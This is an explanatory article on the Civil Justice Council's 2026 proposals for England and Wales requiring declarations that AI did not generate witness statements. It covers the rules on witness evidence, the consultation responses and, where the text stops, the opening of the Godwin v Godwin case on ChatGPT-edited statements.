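# Declarations about AI in witness statements and expert reports: the Civil Justice Council's proposals for England and Wales

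## How witnesses give written evidence in the civil courts of England and Wales

Witnesses in civil cases in England and Wales give most of their evidence in writing. A witness signs a statement before the trial, usually drafted by a solicitor, and at trial it replaces the account the witness would otherwise give aloud. In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council (CJC), the statutory body that advises on civil justice in England and Wales, proposed that statements for trial carry a declaration that artificial intelligence (AI) did not generate their content. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, is mostly about generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or video in response to a user's prompts. A hallucination is something such software has made up that looks real, such as a citation to a case that does not exist.

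The proposed declaration would add to rules that already require a statement to be in the witness's own words. Those rules exist because lawyers were writing too much of their witnesses' evidence long before chatbots were available.

### The Civil Justice Council and how its advice becomes a rule

The Civil Justice Council (CJC) can recommend rules but cannot make them. Its functions under section 6 of the *Civil Procedure Act 1997* include keeping the civil justice system under review, considering how to make it more accessible, fair and efficient, and referring proposals for change to the Lord Chancellor (the government minister responsible for the courts) and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee. According to the CJC's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, its work on AI began at its annual strategy meeting in January 2025, when it agreed to set up a working group on the use of AI by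 legal representatives (the solicitors, barristers and other authorised lawyers who act for the parties). The group's task was to say whether that use needed rules.

The Rule Committee could supply them. It makes the Civil Procedure Rules (CPR), which govern the county court, the High Court and the civil division of the Court of Appeal. Its members are mostly judges, barristers and solicitors, with two people from the advice sector or consumer affairs. Under the 1997 Act, the Committee must consult whomever it thinks appropriate before it makes or amends a rule. At least eight members must sign the new or amended rule. The Lord Chancellor may then allow it or disallow it, giving written reasons for a refusal. An allowed rule goes into a statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation, which either House of Parliament can annul. The Lord Chancellor can also start the process by giving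 the Committee written notice of a purpose that the rules should achieve. The Committee must then make whatever rules it considers necessary for that purpose.

Much of the detail that lawyers work with is in practice directions (PDs), which rank below the CPR and supplement particular parts of it. PD 32 deals with written evidence, PD 35 with experts, and PD 57AC with trial witness statements in one group of courts. When the CJC asks whether AI needs "rules", it means practice directions as well. It treats guidance to lawyers as a separate matter for their professional bodies.

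The Master of the Rolls chairs both the Civil Justice Council (CJC) and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, according to the CJC's *Members’ biographies*. That probably helps CJC proposals get serious consideration, but the Committee does not have to adopt them. The process also takes time. In March 2023, the Committee approved in principle a large package of changes on recoverable legal costs. The policy had already been settled, but the changes did not take effect until that October. The last big reform of witness statements took about three years from the first working group to coming into force.

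The CPR apply only in England and Wales, so "UK courts" is a loose description of the courts they cover. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own courts and procedural rules, which would not change whatever the Rule Committee does about AI.

### From interview to cross-examination

Under CPR rule 32.2, a party who needs a witness to prove a fact at trial generally does so through oral evidence given in public. The side that calls the witness asks its questions first, and the answers are the witness's evidence in chief. At this stage, the advocate may not normally ask leading questions, which are questions that suggest the answer. The other side then cross-examines the witness.

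The witness statement replaces the opening part of that sequence in writing. Rule 32.4 defines it as a signed statement of the evidence that the person would be allowed to give orally. Under rule 32.5, it stands as the evidence in chief of a witness who comes to court, unless the court orders otherwise. The Witness Evidence Working Group, a group of judges and practitioners, reported in *Factual Witness Evidence in Trials before the Business & Property Courts* (2019) that courts seldom order otherwise. Its report led to the most recent reform.

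In a typical case with lawyers on both sides, a solicitor interviews the witness and takes notes. The solicitor, often a junior one, turns the notes into numbered paragraphs in the first person and sends the draft to the witness, who corrects it. In a large case there may be many drafts. The parties usually exchange final versions after disclosure, when each side shows the other its relevant documents, and before the experts report.

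The main constraint on drafting a witness statement is paragraph 18 of the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 32*. The statement "must, if practicable, be in the intended witness's own words", and must also be in the witness's own language and in the first person. Before the direction spelled out the language requirement, Michael Kershaw QC (2012) explained in *In your own words* that "own words" concerns the witness's choice of words within their language. A lawyer who tidies those words can change the evidence without noticing, because witnesses sometimes use a common word in a sense of their own.

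Paragraph 18 has two further requirements that matter for AI. Witnesses must separate what they know from what they have been told or believe, and give the source of the latter. The statement must also describe the process by which it was prepared, "for example, face-to-face, over the telephone, and/or through an interpreter". The second requirement dates from April 2020 (gexall, Civil Litigation Brief). On a natural reading, it would cover a statement that began as a conversation with a chatbot, but its examples all concern how the lawyer and the witness communicated, not what software did to the text afterwards.

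PD 32 requires the witness's own words only "if practicable" and does not forbid a lawyer from drafting the statement. The CJC accepts that a lawyer who transcribes a witness's words complies with it. The Technology and Construction Court guide, which the Working Group quotes, assumes that a professional may prepare the statement, but even then it calls for the witness's own words "so far as practicable".

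A witness statement ends with a statement of truth. The witness confirms that they believe the facts in the document are true, and that they understand that anyone who makes a false statement in it "without an honest belief in its truth" may face proceedings for contempt of court, which can lead to prison. The statement of truth is about facts, so a witness can honestly sign it even if somebody else wrote all of the prose, as long as the facts are right. If a witness statement does not meet PD 32's requirements on form, the court may refuse to admit it and may disallow the cost of preparing it.

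At trial the witness confirms the statement and is cross-examined almost immediately. The Working Group saw advantages in this. Each side learns early what case it has to meet, which helps lawyers to advise and parties to settle, and the trial is shorter, at least in theory. The Working Group also said that the system puts witnesses on the defensive from the outset, and that the judge may never hear them tell the story unprompted. A skilled opponent chooses the topics and frames questions to allow only a yes or a no. Cross-examination becomes an attack on the contents of the statement, and if a lawyer chose the wording, much of the attack falls on that wording.

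### Argument in place of evidence, and what drafting does to memory

In *JD Wetherspoon Plc v Harris and Others*, a High Court judgment of 1 May 2013, the pub company Wetherspoon accused its property agent of dishonesty. It alleged that the agent had acted for someone else in finding sites that Wetherspoon might well have wanted to buy. Three defendant companies relied on a 231-paragraph statement from a Mr Goldberger, who, according to Local Government Lawyer, had played no part in the company at the time of the transaction. Wetherspoon asked the court to strike out most of the statement.

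Sir Terence Etherton, then the Chancellor of the High Court, struck out all but six paragraphs of Mr Goldberger's statement. In a passage quoted by Littleton Chambers, he found that the vast majority of it consisted of facts recited from documents, commentary on them, argument, submissions and opinion, particularly about the commercial property market. Mr Goldberger could have given almost none of this from the witness box, because he had only indirect knowledge of the events and, according to Maitland Chambers' case summary, was not an expert.

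Under the rules, a fact witness gives evidence of what they saw, heard or did. Opinion on a subject such as the property market is for an expert, who works under Part 35 of the CPR and PD 35. The expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the party paying them, and they sign a different statement of truth.

Judges still rely on the Wetherspoon principles, which Mrs Justice O'Farrell restated in *Mansion Place v Fox* in 2021, in a list that vLex's *The Weekly Roundup* reproduces. A statement should contain what the witness could say orally, on the issues where the party wants evidence in chief, and should not argue, comment on the trial documents or quote from them. These rules are easy to understand, but experienced lawyers kept breaking them. The Working Group attributed this partly to the structure of the process. Parties wanted a full account of their factual case on paper,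 both for their own purposes and to show the other side, and no document existed for that. The skeleton argument, a written outline of the legal argument, came only shortly before trial and only summarised the facts, so parties used the witness statement instead. The Working Group also noted that most practising lawyers, and most judges, had little or no experience of commercial trials with oral evidence in chief, and so had lost their sense of what such evidence would contain.

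In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse*, decided in the Commercial Court on 15 November 2013, Mr Justice Leggatt described what preparing for trial does to an honest witness, which is harder for a judge to see than argument in a witness statement. The dispute depended on whether an investor's representative should be bound by the statement of investment objectives that he had signed at the start of the relationship with the bank. A web page headed *Evidence based on recollection* (2021) reproduces the judge's account.

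The witness makes the statement after "refreshing" their memory from documents. These often include the parties' statements of case (the formal documents setting out the claim and defence) and other argumentative material, along with papers the witness never saw at the time. The statement goes through several versions, and months later the witness rereads it, with the documents, before giving evidence. According to an extract that also appears in *Gestmin SGPS Sa v Credit Suisse (UK) Ltd and Another*, this process fixes the contents of the statement in the witness's mind, "whether they be true or false", and the witness comes to remember the paperwork and later interpretations of it more than the events.

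Cross-examination does little to correct this, because the witness is not lying. Mr Justice Leggatt thought it was useful largely for testing the documentary record and for gauging a witness's personality, motives and working practices. In the passage that Mills & Reeve quotes, he warned against assuming that what a confident and honest witness remembers is a reliable guide to the truth.

Commercial courts readily follow *Gestmin*, which another judge, cited by 33 Bedford Row, called "the celebrated judgment". But in a clinical negligence case in 2019, Judge Gore QC said that courts should treat its approach with very great caution. The Quarterly Medical Law Review's *CXB v North West Anglia NHS Foundation Trust [2019] EWHC 2053 (QB)* (2019) reports his reasons: *Gestmin* was not a statement of legal principle, Mr Justice Leggatt had no expert evidence or scientific literature on memory before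 him, and the case was a commercial one about the effect of a signed document. These are good reasons not to discount every witness who remembers a conversation. They are much weaker objections to the narrower point about drafting, which the Working Group made independently. It said that repeated retelling through numerous drafts "may corrupt memory". On that account, a fluent paragraph that the witness did not write could do the same harm whether it came from a solicitor or an AI tool.

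The Working Group also said that a witness's nuanced first account is "beefed up" during drafting into something simpler and firmer, and that witnesses will often sign an "aspirational" version of what they can recall. Two statements then appear to conflict starkly, but at trial the difference turns out to be an unimportant one of perspective.

### Practice Direction 57AC

The Working Group grew out of discussions among Commercial Court judges in late 2017. Its online survey, which ran from October to December 2018, drew 932 responses, nearly all from barristers and solicitors; 30 judges took part, and only three people identified themselves as parties to litigation. Only 6% thought the existing system "fully" produced the best evidence possible, while 48% thought it did so substantially and 45% only partly or not at all. Three quarters of respondents gave reasons for the system's failings.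 Of these, 73% said that statements strayed into legal argument, 72% complained of long recitals from documents, and 55% (roughly four in ten of all respondents) said that statements did not reflect the witness's own evidence. Respondents were self-selected, but they were largely the people who wrote the statements, and they had little reason to exaggerate the system's faults.

Respondents were less enthusiastic about remedies. A requirement for each statement to declare that it was in the witness's own words had significant support but no majority. An overwhelming majority rejected a proposal to let the other side see notes and drafts by lifting legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers, clients and witnesses confidential. The Working Group recommended better guidance, a fuller statement of truth and a certificate from the solicitor. A follow-up report in July 2020 criticised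 "over-long, over-lawyered" statements (quoted in Gatehouse Chambers, *A new approach to witness statements in the Business and Property Courts*, 2021). The Rule Committee then approved PD 57AC (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *New witness statements Practice Direction approved*), which applies to trial witness statements signed on or after 6 April 2021.

It covers the Business and Property Courts, specialist courts that hear commercial, financial, property and construction disputes, with a list of exceptions. The Ministry of Justice publishes the text, which includes an appendix of best practice. Most of the drafting rules follow from the appendix's view of memory, which is close to the one in *Gestmin*: memory is "fluid and malleable", and a person may not know that theirs has changed.

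Where practicable, the lawyer should explain to the witness what a statement is for before taking any evidence. The lawyer should then interview the witness, mainly with open questions. The lawyer should avoid leading questions where practicable, and should not use them at all on important contentious matters. Leading questions are defined broadly to include those that put "information into the mind" of a witness. The lawyer should keep a full, dated record of the interview. If the statement comes from something other than an interview, such as a questionnaire, emails or the witness's own draft, it should say so at the start and describe the process.

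The lawyer may still take primary responsibility for the drafting, but the content "should not go beyond" the interview record, and there should be as few drafts as practicable. If the record has a gap, the lawyer should ask a non-leading question and let the witness answer in their own words. The appendix rules out "proposing content for approval, amendment or rejection by the witness". That wording dates from 2021 and was written with human lawyers in mind, but it also closely describes what happens when someone asks a chatbot to fill out an account and then checks the result for mistakes.

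In addition to the statement of truth, the witness must sign a confirmation that the statement sets out "only my personal knowledge and recollection, in my own words", and that nobody has asked or encouraged them to include anything that is not their own account. This declaration became compulsory even though it had failed to win a majority in the survey. The lawyer must sign a certificate that they have explained the purpose and proper content of the statement to the witness, and that they believe it complies with PD 57AC and paragraph 18 of PD 32. The Working Group had thought such a certificate would expose a named solicitor to criticism and give that solicitor a reason to refuse a client who wanted to include improper material. A court that finds a breach can strike out all or part of the statement, order a redraft, make the offending party pay costs, or require the witness to give evidence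 in chief orally.

These requirements apply only in the Business and Property Courts. In an ordinary personal injury or debt claim, a witness signs the statement of truth under PD 32, and no general rule requires the lawyer to certify anything about how the statement was prepared. Even in the Business and Property Courts, a party without a lawyer does not need a lawyer's certificate, and the rules about interviews and drafting from notes do not apply to that party's statements.

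The reform did not end the old habits either. NIPC Law's *Practice* (2025) describes *Leeds Plywood & Doors Ltd v Deanta UK Ltd*, in which the defendant objected that 20 paragraphs of a statement merely described documents, commented on them or complained about disclosure. The claimant conceded that the paragraphs were comment but said they were helpful. The judge agreed they were helpful but held that they belonged in a skeleton argument or oral submissions because they were not evidence.

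Anyone who reads the statement can see that sort of breach. But the Working Group warned that over-lawyered evidence, which does not reflect what the witness would have said, will in most cases not come to light until after the trial, when the judge has made findings of fact. The interview record would often reveal it sooner, but PD 57AC did not change the rules on privilege, so the other side does not ordinarily see the record.

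## The February 2026 proposal for witness statements and the responses to it

The CJC assigned the question of AI in court documents to an eight-person working group. Lord Justice Birss, then Deputy Head of Civil Justice, chaired it, with Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court as his deputy. The CJC's project page lists four of its own members: John Sorabji, a barrister; John Cuss, a solicitor; Professor Sue Prince, a lay representative; and Dan Hoadley, a digital technology specialist. Shobana Iyer represented the Bar Council and Lisa McClory the Law Society, the professional bodies for barristers and solicitors.

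The CJC had agreed to form the group in January 2025, but the legal press did not learn of it until early summer. *UK's Civil Justice Council establishes artificial intelligence-focused working group* (So, 2025) reported that Lord Justice Birss had hinted at it during a panel at London International Disputes Week. The remit at first covered only AI use by legal representatives, but it expanded at the group's request to include experts who use AI themselves. It did not cover judges, people without lawyers, or anyone who deliberately uses AI to put false evidence before a court. Someone who forges evidence would presumably be as willing to sign a false declaration as a false statement of truth, so the proposal makes more sense as a safeguard for honest witnesses and lawyers, whose software may change the evidence without anyone intending it.

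The interim report came out on 17 February 2026, and the consultation ran from that day until midnight on 14 April. The declaration that AI had not been used would have applied only to witness statements, while experts would have had to identify and explain their use of AI.

The Civil Justice Council wanted no declaration for most documents. In October 2025 the judiciary had advised judges that lawyers who use AI responsibly need not mention it, though this depends on context. The Council took a similar position on statements of case and skeleton arguments, which would only have to name the lawyer responsible for them. It proposed declarations essentially only for evidence that AI had helped to generate and that a party wanted the court to accept.

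### Three kinds of witness statement

No rule dealt with the use of AI in witness statements. The 2025 edition of the *White Book*, the standard practitioners' commentary on the CPR, acknowledged this but said that the emphasis on a witness's own words "generally appears to preclude any use of generative AI in drafting them". If that is right, the proposed declaration would add very little to what the rules already forbade, and its main effect would be to make a lawyer confirm compliance in writing. But the commentary is not a rule, and lawyers were also unsure about much more minor uses of AI. The working group had heard it suggested that even using AI to help transcribe an interview would contravene PD 57AC, the practice direction for trial statements in the Business and Property Courts.

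The group divided witness statements into those that are not for trial, those for trial under PD 57AC, and those for trial under Part 32 of the CPR alone.

Parties often need written evidence before a trial, for instance to ask for an injunction or more time, and sometimes the lawyer is the witness. The group saw no relevant difference between a statement of this kind and a statement of case. It therefore proposed that, as with a statement of case, a named legal representative would take professional responsibility for preparing the statement and no further rule would apply. It was not sure whether naming the firm would be enough. It also suggested an alternative, under which lawyers would have to mention AI unless they had used it only for certain purposes. These included grammar checking and transcription, as well as help with drafting passages on the background facts or the history of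 the proceedings, which the group said "might appear to be unobjectionable". It did not suggest allowing such drafting help for trial statements.

PD 57AC exists to keep lawyers' words and suggestions out of a witness's account, and the group found it hard to see how anyone could achieve that while using AI to produce text. It also gave a practical reason: unless the lawyer has to keep notes or a recording of the interview, a statement prepared with AI may mislead, because nobody can compare it with what the witness said. This argument is a little odd when applied to PD 57AC, which already directs lawyers to keep a full record of the interview. However, the other side does not ordinarily see that record, so it helps only if the witness's own lawyers check the statement against it.

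The concern about missing records is stronger in ordinary claims under Part 32, where no general rule requires the lawyer to keep them. The proposal would also have changed more in these claims. The group considered that it had no remit to extend the whole PD 57AC regime to the other civil courts, but it wanted to adopt the lawyer's certificate from that regime and limit it to AI. A solicitor in a road accident claim, who currently certifies nothing about the drafting, would have had to certify that AI did not write the statement.

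The Part 32 proposal was loosely drafted. Read literally, the interim report calls for a declaration only "if AI has been used, other than for transcription", so a lawyer who had used no AI would not need to declare anything. But the consultation question on the proposal is about a declaration on every trial statement that a lawyer helps to prepare. The question is almost certainly the better guide to what the group meant.

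### What the lawyer would have declared

The declaration would state that AI "has not been used for the purposes of generating" the content of the statement. The group added in brackets that this included "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". A very similar rule already applied in New South Wales.

The words in brackets extend "generating" well beyond writing a statement from a prompt, which is how most people would understand it. Under the proposal, software would also generate content by changing sentences that the witness had supplied. It alters evidence if it changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday", and embellishes it if it adds a detail the witness never gave. It strengthens evidence if "I think he knew" becomes "he knew", and dilutes it if "he screamed at me" becomes "he raised his voice". These changes all affect what the court learns. The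 group also listed rephrasing, which need not change the substance, so a lawyer could not have defended an AI redraft by showing that it was accurate.

The lawyer would make the declaration, not the witness. The interim report's summary places the duty on legal representatives, and under the Part 32 proposal the lawyer would add the declaration alongside the witness's statement of truth. In a news item about its response, however, the Bar Council described a rule "requiring witnesses to sign a declaration".

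It matters whether the solicitor or the witness signs the declaration, because they know different things. A solicitor knows which software the firm used, but has no direct knowledge of what the witness did before emailing a first draft. The proposed wording, that AI "has not been used", covers use by anyone. A careful solicitor would therefore have had to ask the witness and decide how far to believe the answer. The interim report contains no guidance on what enquiries would be enough. The group also did not propose a new penalty for a false or missing declaration, so the court would have had to rely on its existing powers, such as refusing to admit the statement.

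### Administrative uses

The group wanted to exempt everyday software, so it defined "administrative uses" as those in which technology only corrects spelling or grammar, provides transcription, operates as accessibility software or helps with formatting, and "otherwise does not generate substantive content". A lawyer could use AI in any of these ways and still sign the declaration.

The interim report describes the exemption differently in different places. It covers grammar in the introduction, "non-text generating purposes" in the discussion of PD 57AC, and only transcription in the Part 32 proposal. The group also considered a lawyer who uses AI to correct a witness's grammar or to put the witness's point more clearly, and remarked that this "would appear to go beyond what is permitted". So the introduction exempts grammar correction, but this remark suggests it is a breach, at least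 when combined with other improvements.

Software makes it harder to separate administrative uses from substantive ones. Changing "recieve" to "receive" is plainly administrative, but many writing tools offer in the same menu to correct a sentence, shorten it or make it sound more professional. In the Birmingham Law Society's *Response to consultation on CJC The Use of AI* (2026), the society's Legal Tech Committee pointed out that a tool may start with administrative functions and go on to suggest wording or produce summaries that affect the substance. The committee proposed that the exemption should depend mainly on whether the use affects the document's meaning or evidential content.

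Transcription has a similar problem. Some meeting software produces a word-for-word transcript, which falls within the exemption, and some produces a summary of what people said. The software selects the content and wording of a summary, so if a solicitor drafts the statement from one, AI has shaped the evidence before the drafting begins. The interim report does not deal with these summaries.

### One answer in four versions

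An invented example shows how the proposal would have worked. After a warehouse fire, the parties disagree about whether the manager, Dave, knew that someone had turned off the sprinklers. A solicitor asks a former supervisor what happened that week, and records the answer:

> "Er, it was the Tuesday. No, Wednesday, I think it was the Wednesday. I've gone up the office and I've said to Dave, that valve's off again. And he's sort of nodded. He was on the phone, mind. I can't say he took it in."

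A verbatim transcript records only these words. It loses the pauses and tone of voice, but it is the witness's own account, and the proposal treats it the same whether a secretary or a program typed it. It can still contain serious errors. If the program transcribes "can't" as "can", the witness appears to say that Dave did take it in, which reverses the evidence on the point in dispute. The working group observed that no rule requires a lawyer to check an automatic transcript.

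The solicitor then tidies the answer for the statement:

> "I think it was the Wednesday. I went up to the office and said to Dave, 'That valve's off again.' He sort of nodded. He was on the phone, mind, and I can't say he took it in."

This is close to what a good solicitor would do. It keeps the witness's doubts and turn of phrase, but the court will not learn from it that the witness first said Tuesday.

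Suppose that the solicitor had instead pasted the transcript into a chatbot and asked for a professional version:

> "On Wednesday I attended the office and informed Dave that the valve had been shut off again. He nodded in acknowledgement, although he was on the telephone at the time."

The revised version omits "I think", which makes the date sound more certain than the witness made it. It changes "sort of nodded" to "nodded in acknowledgement", which strongly suggests that Dave understood, and it leaves out the admission that he may not have taken it in. The witness said only that the valve was off, but "had been shut off" suggests that somebody did it. "Attended" and "informed" only rephrase the original, but few supervisors use those words when they talk.

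It would be unfair to leave the comparison there, since it sets a careful solicitor against a careless machine. A chatbot with better instructions could easily have produced the lighter edit, and plenty of solicitors have written "attended" and "informed". The proposal gives these results if either of them could have produced any version:

| Version of the answer | Produced by the solicitor | Produced by AI |
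|---|---|---|
| Verbatim transcript | Lawyer can sign the declaration | Lawyer can sign, because transcription is exempt |
| Light edit that keeps the doubts | Lawyer can sign | Lawyer cannot sign, because the software rephrased the evidence |
| Formal version that drops the doubts | Lawyer can sign, but the statement is not in the witness's own words | Lawyer cannot sign |

### May a lawyer reword what a machine may not?

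Light editing is the difficult case. The lawyer could sign the declaration if a solicitor had typed the edited sentences but not if software had produced them, even though the judge would read the same words and they would have the same effect.

*Deploying Artificial Intelligence Responsibly* (2026), an academic response to the consultation, makes the general argument against drawing such a line. It argues that the decisive question for the law is who must answer for the words, not what generated them. A lawyer is responsible for a document whether they relied on a trainee, worked in a hurry or used a language model. This reasoning is hard to fault for a skeleton argument. It works less well for a witness statement, because the court needs the witness's own recollection, and the lawyer's responsibility cannot supply that. The value of the evidence depends on where the words came from, though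 by that test a solicitor's words are no more the witness's own than a chatbot's are.

There are practical reasons for treating drafting by a solicitor differently from drafting by AI. The solicitor heard the answer and can ask another question if a phrase is unclear. The solicitor also owes professional duties of honesty to the court, and in a PD 57AC case signs a certificate and risks criticism by name. In its April 2026 response, the Bar Council stressed that a language model can appear to reason like a person although it "does not understand meaning in a way that a human would". On that view, a solicitor is more likely to see that "sort of" matters in "sort of nodded". The Birmingham Law Society committee added that AI may subtly change the emphasis, confidence, chronology, level of detail or tone of an account, even if nobody intends it. A reader checking a fluent paragraph for factual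 mistakes can easily miss such changes.

These reasons justify caution about the process, but they do not fully justify where the proposal draws the line. A solicitor who compares each sentence of an AI draft with the recording and restores an "I think" that the draft left out has arguably protected the evidence better than a colleague who typed a statement from memory and patchy notes. The survey that led to PD 57AC also gives little reason for confidence in lawyers' own record of drafting statements.

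The working group said that the relationship between what the rules let lawyers do and the use of AI "bears examination", but its own examination is brief and ambiguous. It remarked that using AI to improve a witness's expression would appear to go beyond what the rules permit, and noted in the same sentence that a lawyer might make such improvements personally. It did not make clear whether a lawyer who did so would also breach the rules. If so, the group was applying the same limits to lawyers and software, and merely asking for a declaration about software. If not, it was allowing lawyers to make improvements themselves that they could not use AI to make.

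The proposed declaration would have covered rephrasing by AI but not by a lawyer. This difference is tolerable in the Business and Property Courts, because PD 57AC already limits what the lawyer may write and makes the lawyer certify compliance. It is much starker in ordinary claims under Part 32, where a solicitor could have rewritten a witness's whole account, truthfully declared that no AI had rephrased it, and certified nothing about the rewriting. A judge might even have taken the declaration as some assurance that the words were the witness's. To deal with that, the declaration would have had to cover redrafting by anyone, which would have brought in much of the wider PD 57AC regime that the group had put outside its remit.

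The Birmingham committee saw the same link but worried about the opposite result, so it asked for wording that would not "cast doubt on routine and proper legal support in the preparation of witness statements".

### Support from the professional bodies

The Bar Council agreed with the declaration for both kinds of trial statement. (In the question list in the Civil Justice Council's *CJC The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents Consultation* (2026), a heading is numbered as question 4, so some responses number questions 11 and 12, on trial statements, as 10 and 11.) The Bar Council based its argument on leading questions as well as on the witness's own words. It said that most of the relevant tools enhance text and suggest what the user should write, and that it would be inconsistent to let a program suggest an answer to a witness when a solicitor may not.

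The Bar Council took the working group's argument further. If AI generates the content of a statement, the words may not be the witness's, and the statement may assert facts that the witness would not have volunteered. These risks arise whether or not the statement is for trial, so the Bar Council could find no principled reason to confine the declaration to trial statements. It wanted the same prohibition for any part of a non-trial statement that deals with a disputed or potentially disputed fact.

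This is a strong point, because a judge may decide whether to freeze a defendant's assets on written statements alone, without any cross-examination, and AI embellishment could do more damage there than at a trial. But many non-trial statements are a solicitor's account of correspondence and missed deadlines, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory or choice of words. The Bar Council's test of disputed fact would separate the two kinds of statement reasonably well, although lawyers would have to predict what the other side would dispute.

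After a meeting on 24 March 2026, the Birmingham Law Society committee agreed "in substance" with the declaration for trial statements and the lighter approach for other statements. It suggested that the rules should test whether AI "generates, alters or materially influences substantive content", which is close to the test that the working group eventually chose. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026), the test in the final report is whether AI "generated or influenced" a statement's substantive content.

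The Law Society was supportive in more general terms. Carey's *Law Society supports disclosure obligations for AI use in court documents* reports that it wanted "new, straightforward and pragmatic obligations" to disclose AI use, or to declare that there had been none, "in prescribed circumstances". Carey does not mention trial witness statements specifically, but a declaration of non-use for one class of document fits that description. The Law Society preferred an incremental approach over immediate changes to the CPR, with guidance and training in place before any rule took effect, and interim measures so that lawyers would know what was expected of them. It asked the Solicitors Regulation Authority to review its code of conduct and issue clear guidance on AI in court documents. New Law Journal's *Guarding courts from the hazards of AI* includes witness statements among the documents the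 Law Society had in mind.

The Bar Council and the Law Society each had a representative in the group that wrote the proposal, so their broad support is not very surprising. The Bar Council's wish to extend the declaration is better evidence of opinion at the Bar than its support for the proposal.

### The case for relying on existing duties

The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), whose members act for injured claimants, opposed the declaration. Most of its members' work falls outside the Business and Property Courts, and APIL answered "Not applicable" to the question about PD 57AC. The Part 32 proposal would have affected its members directly.

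APIL agreed that statements should always be in the witness's own words, and wanted AI limited to basic functions such as correcting grammar and spelling. It also accepted that AI "can essentially redraft a claimant's entire words". But it objected to enforcing the principle through a declaration, arguing that existing professional standards already make lawyers answerable for what they file and that a declaration would invite satellite litigation, meaning costly side disputes about procedure that do nothing to resolve the claim. It preferred guidance that would restate the principle and remind witnesses that AI can change the meaning and tone of what they say.

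APIL's most specific worry was about source documents. A witness may prepare a statement using documents that AI has written, such as a meeting summary, and an opponent who detects traces of AI may then challenge the declaration. The proposed wording partly addresses this because it covers only AI used "for the purposes of" generating the statement. If a witness quotes a report that an employer's AI software produced two years earlier, nobody used AI for that purpose. This is less clear if the solicitor asks AI to prepare a chronology for the interview and the witness then repeats its phrases. APIL wanted guidance on this point, which the proposal would have needed with or without a formal rule.

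The fear of satellite litigation has some basis in experience. Parties in the Business and Property Courts have gone to judges with lists of paragraphs that they say break PD 57AC, and an AI declaration would give them one more thing to argue about. The working group had rejected a declaration for statements of case for much the same reason. It said that as AI becomes part of ordinary legal software, people will find it harder to tell when someone has used it, and a declaration may lead to more questions and delay. The group did not explain why this would be less of a problem for witness statements. It would presumably say that the extra questions and delay are justified where the court relies on a person's memory.

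Press coverage made APIL sound more hostile than its response was. Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements “would reduce efficiency”* ended with a remark by the association's president, Matthew Tuff, that a declaration "would be overkill". In APIL's *AI declarations would be “overkill”* (2026), Tuff makes the remark about a declaration that a legal representative has used AI, just before a reference to the option of requiring such a declaration in statements of case.

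### Witnesses who need help to write

A ban on rephrasing most affects people who find it hard to put their account into writing. The exemption for accessibility software helps some of them. A blind witness can have a draft read aloud by a screen reader, and a witness who cannot type can dictate, since neither tool alters the wording. But some people with dyslexia, or with speech affected by a stroke, use AI to turn fragments into whole sentences. Such a tool is accessibility software, but it also rephrases the evidence. Because the definition of administrative uses excludes anything that generates substantive content, the lawyer probably could not sign the declaration if a witness had used one.

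Witnesses with limited English face a related difficulty. Under the rules, they should give the statement in their own language, with a translation, and the group consulted separately on machine translation. But many people get by in English at work and would rather give evidence in it. If one of them writes "he say me the machine is broke", a grammar checker may produce an acceptable sentence, but at some point correction becomes rephrasing. A solicitor could make the same correction and still sign the declaration. This unequal treatment of lawyers and software puts these witnesses at a financial disadvantage, because a solicitor costs much more than a chatbot.

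In its interim report, the group suggested a rule under which a party could ask the court for permission to use AI for a legitimate purpose. It accepted that parties could probably apply already, but thought an express rule might help. The Birmingham Law Society committee favoured a general power of this kind, mainly for unusual or technically complex cases. APIL thought existing procedures were sufficient, and the Bar Council preferred to let the courts decide on uses of AI case by case. Applying to the court would allow a disabled witness to be open and honest about using AI, but it would take time and money that a small claim may not justify. A short exemption for AI that a witness uses because of a disability, combined with a duty to keep the original words, would be simpler, but the interim report does not include one.

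### The update of 30 June 2026

The CJC published an update on the consultation on 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The working group found "a high degree of alignment" among respondents on statements of case and skeleton arguments, but "different views" on whether courts needed additional safeguards or disclosure requirements for witness statements.

Although respondents disagreed about the proposal, the group described a consistent concern for the authenticity of evidence and the witness's personal recollection, in passages quoted in Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026). Respondents feared that AI might reshape or embellish evidence "in ways that may not be immediately apparent". But the group added that many of these worries overlapped with existing principles on preparing and testing evidence, rather than being new problems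 created by AI. It therefore had to consider whether statements of truth, disclosure obligations and cross-examination were already enough.

Cross-examination can expose a witness who cannot explain a phrase in their own statement. But all three mechanisms existed throughout the years when lawyers over-drafted statements, and the courts still saw a need to introduce PD 57AC.

The group was clearly somewhat less confident than it had been in February. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reports that it was now exploring whether it could find a proportionate and workable approach to witness statements at all, and whether any form of disclosure would help the administration of justice or complicate it. The group was ready to support more transparency from experts and, subject to finalisation, to leave the position on lawyers' own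 drafting unchanged. It planned further research on witness statements before sending a draft report to the CJC, with the final report to follow later in the year.

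## Godwin v Godwin: witness statements put through ChatGPT

The trial in *Godwin v Godwin* [2026] EWHC 923 (Ch) began in Leeds on 14 April 2026, the last day of the CJC's consultation. Two witnesses had put their statements through ChatGPT. Neither side had a lawyer, so the proposed declaration would not have applied. But law firms soon began citing the case as a warning, because the judge could not tell how ChatGPT had affected the evidence.

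### A dispute about a burial

Michael Godwin, a retired lift engineer who had lived in the south of France for at least 30 years, died in Leeds in November 2025, aged 95. His surviving sons, William and Jason, could not agree what to do with his body. William arranged a cremation without telling his brother. Jason wanted a burial at Hargeville, west of Paris, where their father's former partner, Arlette Thomas, had reserved plots for herself and their father. Michael had asked to be buried there in a home-made will in 2003, but his relationship with Thomas had ended about 15 years before he died. William brought a claim in January 2026. By the trial, the body had been in an undertaker's mortuary for more than four months.

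The father's wishes were not legally decisive, but they mattered, and part of the evidence about them was what people remembered him saying. As Judge Klein records in *William Quentin Godwin v Jason Peter Godwin* (2026), Jason said his father had told him several times that he wanted to be buried in France. Jason's former wife, Lucie Godwin, said she had heard the same many times over many years. William said that in October 2025 his father had called it a waste of money to take his body back to France.

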